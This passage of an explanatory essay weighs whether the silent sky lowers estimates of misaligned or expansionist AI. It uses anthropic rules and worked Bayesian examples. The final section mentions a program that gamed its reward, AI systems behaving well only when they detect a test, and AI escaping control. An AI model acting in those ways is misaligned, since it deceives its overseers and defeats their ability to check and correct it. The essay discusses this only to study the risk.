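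Xu, who wrote up the argument from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, concludes that it removes the case for a late filter. Simulated observers are most numerous when expanders control nearly all the available resources, which would be impossible if civilisations almost always failed to expand. Once enough civilisations expand to fill the universe, SIA provides little evidence about how often the others fail. It therefore implies that we are probably in a simulation run by an expander, but doesn't support a strong view about the filter outside.

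In a simulation with a faked sky, the silence would also be no evidence about whether expansionist AI is common in the world where the simulation runs. Finnveden expects most simulations to fake the sky, because that would take much less computation than simulating other galaxies. An expansionist AI might even be running the simulation. Cook suggests that expanders could simulate young civilisations to learn what kinds of rivals they might meet.

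If we consider only civilisations on real planets and leave out simulations, SIA again favours a filter ahead. But leaving out simulations needs a justification. Xu points out that anyone who accepts such enormous shifts in probability when arguing for a late filter has no consistent reason to reject them when reasoning about simulations.

### Acting without choosing a rule

In Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, you choose the policy with the best results overall, given that everyone in your position who reasons as you do will make the same choice. The number of copies of you doesn't change your probabilities, and the theory avoids the question of which world we are probably in.

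Suppose again that the worlds with one and a hundred civilisations are equally likely, and that each civilisation can buy a precaution for one unit. The precaution returns 1.5 units to each buyer in the crowded world and nothing in the other. Someone who cares about the total across civilisations would buy, because the gain of 50 in the crowded world outweighs the loss of 1 in the small one. Someone who cares about the average would not, because the gain is only 0.5 and the loss is still 1. A selfish person would buy if they believed SIA but not if they believed SSA, so the same disagreement over whether to buy can come from different values or from different probabilities.

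Cook's results follow this pattern. People who care about total welfare should act as though the chance of being alone in the observable universe were about 0.2 per cent. For those who care about average welfare, the figure is between 70 and 94 per cent, depending on the starting assumptions. Expectations about other expanders can change both conclusions. If meetings usually led to destructive conflict, someone concerned with the total might do better to plan for an empty universe, where more would be at stake. If trade were likely to be very profitable, someone concerned with the average could have reason to plan for a crowded one.

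Anthropic decision theory does not match SIA exactly, even for people who care about the total. A commenter on Finnveden's post compares a theory on which only the Earth has life, but is certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50 per cent chance. SIA favours the first by two to one, because it makes us in particular twice as likely. Anthropic decision theory gives more weight to the second, because it contains far more beings who reason as we do.

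For a late filter, the theory largely cancels the effect of SIA. Suppose that in one world a million civilisations each permanently control a single planetary system, while in another a single civilisation expands to control a million. The first world has a million times as many people making our choice, but each choice affects a millionth as much. Finnveden concludes that someone who cares about the total, and thinks most of what matters lies in the far future, should weigh such worlds mainly by their ordinary probabilities. Concern about expansionist AI then stays at roughly the level already set by evidence about AI.

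The chance of other expanders does affect how the risk from AI compares with other risks. Finnveden expects a misaligned AI to colonise space too, so making AI safe would mainly change what happens to the galaxies we reach, while preventing extinction by other means would change whether anyone from Earth reaches them. If other civilisations would have used their share as well as we would, preventing extinction is worth only 36 per cent as much as if their use of it had no value. The value of making AI safe does not fall in the same way.

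### What changes with the rule

The table compares the rules, using the reference class of civilisations that have not expanded for SSA.

| Question | SSA | SIA, without simulations | SIA, with simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could takeover by an expansionist AI be the Great Filter? | No | No | No |
| Are there other expanders in the observable universe? | Probably not | Almost certainly, if many civilisations can expand | Almost certainly |
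| Is humanity less likely to produce an expander than we thought? | Hardly | Much less likely | No strong view |

The first answer is the same throughout because it never required counting observers. Anthropic decision theory does not alter it either.

Only the third answer bears on how much to fear AI, and it is the least stable. To conclude that the danger from expansionist AI is much lower, one has to accept SIA despite the presumptuous philosopher objection and find a reason not to count simulated observers. Even then, SIA would make it more likely that an AI destroys us without expanding into space.

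## How much silence should change an estimate of AI risk

The silence is evidence about how often civilisations build expansionist AI only if other civilisations existed to build it. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this limits the evidence.

Let *n* be the number of other civilisations that reached our stage near enough and long enough ago for us to see what became of them. Let *q* be the chance that each one became a visible expander. If their fates are independent, the probability of silence is

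(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose that *n* is either 0 or 100, that *q* is either 0.01 or 0.5, and that all four combinations are equally likely.

| *n* | *q* | Probability of silence | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 25% | 42% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 25% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.5 | practically 0 | 25% | practically 0 |

The silence lowers the chance that *q* is 0.5 only from 50 to 42 per cent. It rules out a hundred neighbours with a *q* of 0.5, but if we have no neighbours, we would observe silence whatever the value of *q*. The estimate of *n* changes more, with the chance that we have no neighbours rising from 50 to 85 per cent.

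If the prior probability of *n* = 0 had been 10 per cent instead of 50, the probability that *q* is 0.5 would have fallen to 19 per cent. An argument that makes civilisations seem more common, such as Mills and colleagues' case against hard steps, therefore makes the silence more informative about AI.

However, more neighbours do not always make the silence more informative. If *n* were either 0 or 10,000, with even odds, the silence would leave our estimate of *q* unchanged. Ten thousand civilisations would almost certainly have produced a visible expander even at *q* = 0.01, so the silence would imply that *n* was 0 at either value of *q*. The silence can distinguish two values of *q* only if *n* might be large enough to make a visible expander likely at the higher value but not at the lower one.

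### The ceiling on the evidence

We can work out the most that silence could ever do. For a given *q*, its overall probability is the sum, over every possible *n*, of

*P*(*n*) × (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The first term, for *n* = 0, is just *P*(*n* = 0), whatever *q* is. The other terms can't be negative, so the probability of silence is never less than *P*(*n* = 0). It is also never more than 1. The silence therefore cannot favour one value of *q* over another by more than

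1 ÷ *P*(*n* = 0)

The next table applies this limit to someone who starts out 50 or 10 per cent sure that *q* is high.

| Chance that *n* = 0 | Ceiling on the likelihood ratio | Lowest that 50% can fall | Lowest that 10% can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 32% | 3.1 | 24% | 3% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 0.1% |

The change will usually be smaller than this ceiling. It reaches the ceiling only if the low value of *q* is practically zero and the high value would make silence practically impossible once we had any neighbours. The ceiling does not depend on how fast machines travel, whether they hide or whether civilisations share a fate, since none of this matters if we have no neighbours.

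*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives some idea of where the ceiling might lie. Its figures of 41 per cent for being alone in the galaxy and 32 per cent for being alone in the observable universe, which come only from uncertainty about the origin of life, give ceilings of about 2.4 and 3.1. (The paper's higher figures of 52 and 38 per cent are less suitable here, because they also allow for civilisations that exist but are short-lived or hard to detect.)

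How much the silence should lower an estimate depends heavily on the starting assumptions. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* assumes that about 10<sup>22</sup> planets could support life and uses three probabilities: that life begins, that it then reaches our stage, and that it then spreads visibly. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each probability, the silence lowers the expected value of the third from 50 to about 4 per cent, by a rough calculation from the paper's formula. If every power of ten down to 10<sup>-100</sup> is equally likely instead, the silence lowers it only from 0.434 to 0.425 per cent.

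The difference arises because the chance of having no neighbours is practically zero under the first assumption and about 98 per cent under the second. The paper calls the first assumption unreasonable because it all but rules out very small probabilities before anyone has looked at the evidence.

The ceiling assumes that *n* and *q* are unrelated. But some possible universes may favour complexity at every stage, while others hinder it at every stage. If so, civilisations would tend to be common where expansion is easy. If the chance of having no neighbours were 10 per cent when *q* is 0.5 but 90 per cent when *q* is 0.01, the silence would lower the chance that *q* is 0.5 from 50 to about 10 per cent. The ceiling would then depend on the chance of having no neighbours when *q* is high, which is 10 per cent in this example. But nobody has shown that the chemistry of life's origin has much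 to do with what AI does.

Silence should change the estimate less if we might have overlooked the expanders. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* distinguishes separate failures to detect individual civilisations from a systematic failure that would hide all of them. If there are many civilisations, separate failures are unlikely to hide every one, but a systematic failure still would. With a 20 per cent chance of systematic failure, the first example's estimate falls to 45 per cent instead of 42, and its ceiling drops from 2 to about 1.7.

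These limits are a problem for anyone who uses the silence to set AI risk aside. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* concludes that "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, is not a useful number. But to lower the probability of a high *q* from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the silence would have to be about 25 times as likely if *q* is low as if it is high. That is possible only for someone who gives *n* = 0 a probability of 4 per cent or less.

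### Getting past the ceiling with SIA

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which gives more weight to worlds with more observers who could be you, makes the silence much stronger evidence. In the example, a world where *n* is 100 contains 101 civilisations at our stage, including ours, and a world where *n* is 0 contains only ours. Weighting the worlds by 101 and 1 reduces the chance of having no neighbours from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent before we look at the sky. Once we take the silence into account, the chance that *q* is 0.5 falls to 2.6 per cent.

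Olson and Ord's rule, which divides the probability of each *q* by *q*, gives almost the same answer, 2 per cent, although their model lets the number of civilisations range over many powers of ten and includes the time expanders take to fill space.

In their model, the estimate of *q* stays the same whether a search finds no expanders or several. A search measures how often expanders arise, which is the rate at which civilisations reach our stage multiplied by *q*. If a discovery doubled our estimate of that product, doubling the number of civilisations could explain it, whatever *q* was. An expander in a distant galaxy would be equally consistent with a few civilisations that usually expand and with many that seldom do.

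SIA lowers the odds of passing every shared obstacle, including the deadly ones, so a low *q* is not harmless even if some civilisations fail to expand because they choose to give up advanced technology. Suppose the chance of surviving until expansion is possible is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent. SIA favours the lower figure by nine to one, so the average chance of survival falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

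The result depends heavily on the lowest value of *q* considered. Someone who treats every power of ten from one in 10,000 up to 1 as equally likely starts with an average *q* of 11 per cent, and SIA reduces it to 0.09 per cent. Extending the range down to one in a million lowers the starting average only to 7 per cent, but SIA then reduces it to about 0.001 per cent. Nobody has evidence about alien civilisations that would justify choosing one limit over the other.

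Olson and Ord's proposed test, progress towards fast spacecraft, could come well before humanity is ready to expand. If SIA is right, they expect Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send a small spacecraft to another star at a fifth of the speed of light, to run into frustrating and unforeseen difficulties.

As Xu argued, SIA's pessimistic conclusion about our survival also depends on leaving out simulated observers. When Tristan Cook included them in the Center on Long-Term Risk model, SIA even favoured the hypothesis that humanity is unusually likely to expand.

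### Aligned and misaligned expanders

So far, *q* has covered every kind of expander. Let *a* be the chance that a civilisation becomes an expander that serves its makers' aims, and *m* the chance that it produces a misaligned one. If both kinds are equally visible, the probability of silence is

(1 − *a* − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The silence is evidence only about the sum of *a* and *m*, so it can lower our estimate of that sum without changing our estimate of the ratio between them. If we expect nine in ten expanders to be machines that overthrew their makers, an empty sky gives us no reason to lower that proportion, so it does not show that alignment is easy.

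In the first example, suppose that half of all expanders are misaligned, whether *q* is high or low. The silence then lowers humanity's chance of producing a misaligned expander from 12.8 to 10.9 per cent, and its chance of producing an aligned one by the same amount. The chance of producing neither rises from 74.5 to 78.3 per cent.

Whether this is good news depends on what happens to civilisations that never expand. If half of them are destroyed, by AI or by something else, the total chance of disaster is 50 per cent both before and after we take the silence into account. The silence only makes it more likely that a disaster would stay on one planet.

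People on AI forums have argued that aligned and misaligned expansionist AIs would not be equally visible, and some expect the aligned ones to be harder to notice. Evolution can produce creatures that respect one another's territory or leave some resources alone. An AI that shared its makers' values might show similar restraint, whereas values that result from a programming mistake would rarely include it. The silence would then be stronger evidence against misaligned AI than against aligned AI.

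Even a restrained AI would have reason to expand. Its makers would probably want energy and safety for a very long time, and it might need to claim territory before a misaligned rival did. A rule against harming living things would hardly slow it down, since most star systems are probably lifeless. Some aligned AIs might still stay in their home systems, but even a small minority that spread could leave signs we would detect.

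A related argument is that an aligned AI might spare inhabited worlds. The Earth's survival would then be evidence that no misaligned AI has come here, but an aligned one could have come and left us alone. This argument assumes that an aligned AI would care about strangers, but its makers might have no interest in life on Earth. Even an AI that spared the Earth could use the uninhabited stars nearby, where we would probably notice it.

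Even a large difference in visibility between aligned and misaligned expanders would change the estimate only slightly. Suppose *q* is 0.02, *n* is equally likely to be 0 or 100, and it is equally likely that nine in ten expanders are aligned or that nine in ten are misaligned. Suppose also that we would notice every misaligned expander but only half of the aligned ones. The silence then raises the chance that most expanders are aligned from 50 to 54 per cent.

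The silence may count more heavily against the existence of aligned AIs than misaligned ones. An AI that cared about all living things might introduce itself or relieve some of the suffering on Earth, and neither has happened. A misaligned AI would have no such reason to make itself known. This argument applies only to AIs that care about strangers.

Misaligned AI might also be less likely to spread because the fault in its goals could eventually break it. Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, imagines an AI whose goals change whenever it examines them, contradict one another or stop making sense as it learns more about the world. Most such systems would crash, but a few might first become powerful enough to destroy themselves and their makers.

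A commenter objected that if 100,000 AIs had failed in this way, at least one should have launched self-replicating probes before it broke down. Raiden replied that weapons may be much easier to build than probes, and that the failures need only be common enough to make the silence unsurprising. That condition is demanding with 100,000 AIs, because even odds of silence would require each AI to have at most about a one in 144,000 chance of launching a working probe.

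If Raiden is right, the silence is hardly evidence against misaligned AI. The silence would even suggest that alignment is extremely hard, since most of the destroyed civilisations presumably thought they had solved it when they switched their AI on. The arguments in both directions rest on guesses about alien goals and engineering, so treating the two kinds of expander as equally visible is a reasonable default.

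### When two warnings are better than one

A late filter and an expansionist AI are unlikely both to lie ahead of us, so convincing evidence for both would be strange. In a 2019 paper in *Foresight*, Miller examined this situation using Bayesian models in which we know that at most one of two dangers is real but receive evidence for both. Miller suggests from these models that evidence for both could be better news than evidence for only one.

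Whether it is better news depends on where the evidence comes from. In another invented example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a late filter will destroy us, a 20 per cent chance that AI will, and a 60 per cent chance that neither will. Suppose first that each danger has its own independent alarm, which goes off 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. Then suppose instead that a single forecaster issues both warnings, and is either perfectly reliable or an alarmist who always predicts every disaster.

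| Warnings received | Chance of safety, independent alarms | Chance of safety, one forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 25% | 0% |
| AI and a late filter | 14% | 60% |

If we are warned of two disasters that cannot both happen, at least one warning must be false. When the warnings come from independent alarms, the second is still more bad news, because it is more likely that one alarm has failed than that both have. When they come from a single forecaster, the second is very good news, because a reliable forecaster would never make both predictions. We would know that the forecaster was an alarmist and could ignore both.

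The case for a late filter and the case for dangerous AI seem mostly independent. The first rests mainly on the self-indication assumption (SIA), and the second on how goals work and how AI systems behave, so a mistake in one would not reveal a mistake in the other. But both involve long chains of reasoning about events that nobody has seen, and a contradiction between them is a reason to trust such reasoning a little less.

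The contradiction also disappears if the AI doesn't expand, because evidence for both dangers might then be two signs of the same one.

In a comment on Raiden's post, James_Miller argued that a late filter is more likely to be something nobody fears. Many people fear AI, so other species might have feared it too, and some might have decided not to build it. The comment's example of an unfeared filter was a quirk of physics that makes the first radio on a planet destroy the planet, which no species would discover in time.

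Another commenter thought that a hundred or so known risks, arriving at about the same time and worsening one another, could be enough to destroy every civilisation. James_Miller accepted this if fewer than a hundred civilisations had died in our galaxy, but not if more than about 10,000 had, because some of those might have had a single long-lived ruler who could ban any technology that looked dangerous.

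### Comparing silence with direct evidence about AI

Direct evidence comes from the AI systems people are building. Researchers can give a system opportunities to misbehave, record what it does when people use it, and examine how it works inside. Thorstad describes a very simple case, in which a tomato-watering program found a way to get its reward without doing its job.

A toy program like this is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but researchers can build on it. They can change the reward, try a more capable system and check whether the behaviour returns. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* points out that the silence is a single observation we cannot repeat. According to the paper, most sciences have either independent evidence for their starting assumptions or enough data to eventually outweigh them, but research on the Fermi paradox has neither.

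If five independent experiments each gave results twice as probable under a high *q* as under a low one, together they would favour the high value by 32 to 1, about ten times the ceiling of 3.1 for silence. Real experiments often share methods and test similar systems, so five of them would provide weaker evidence than this, but new experiments can correct for the weaknesses of earlier ones.

Direct evidence is also about our own civilisation, whereas the silence is evidence about AI on Earth only if that AI resembles AI built elsewhere, by species with other histories and from designs we know nothing about. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that *q* is the same for humanity as for everyone else, and a 50 per cent chance that the two are unrelated. In the first example, the silence then lowers the chance that our own *q* is 0.5 from 50 to 46 per cent, rather than to 42 per cent.

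The two kinds of evidence can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose that *q* is the same everywhere, and that research on AI systems has produced results that would be ten times as probable if *q* were 0.5 as if it were 0.01.

| Assumptions about neighbours | After silence alone | After silence and direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *n* = 0 starts at 50% | 42% | 88% |
| *n* = 0 starts at 10% | 19% | 70% |
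| *n* = 0 starts at 50%, with SIA | 2.6% | 21% |

Without SIA, the direct evidence outweighs the silence even for someone who began 90 per cent sure that we had neighbours. With SIA, the silence favours the lower *q* by about 38 to 1, so the direct evidence would have to be nearly four times as strong to cancel it.

Present-day experiments may not be very informative about *q*. A system that cannot yet overpower anyone may behave differently from one that can, and good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the system can detect the test. Experiments also provide more evidence about whether an AI would escape control than about whether it would then settle other galaxies. But the escape is what matters to the people on its home planet, and the silence is hardly evidence about that unless the AI then spreads.
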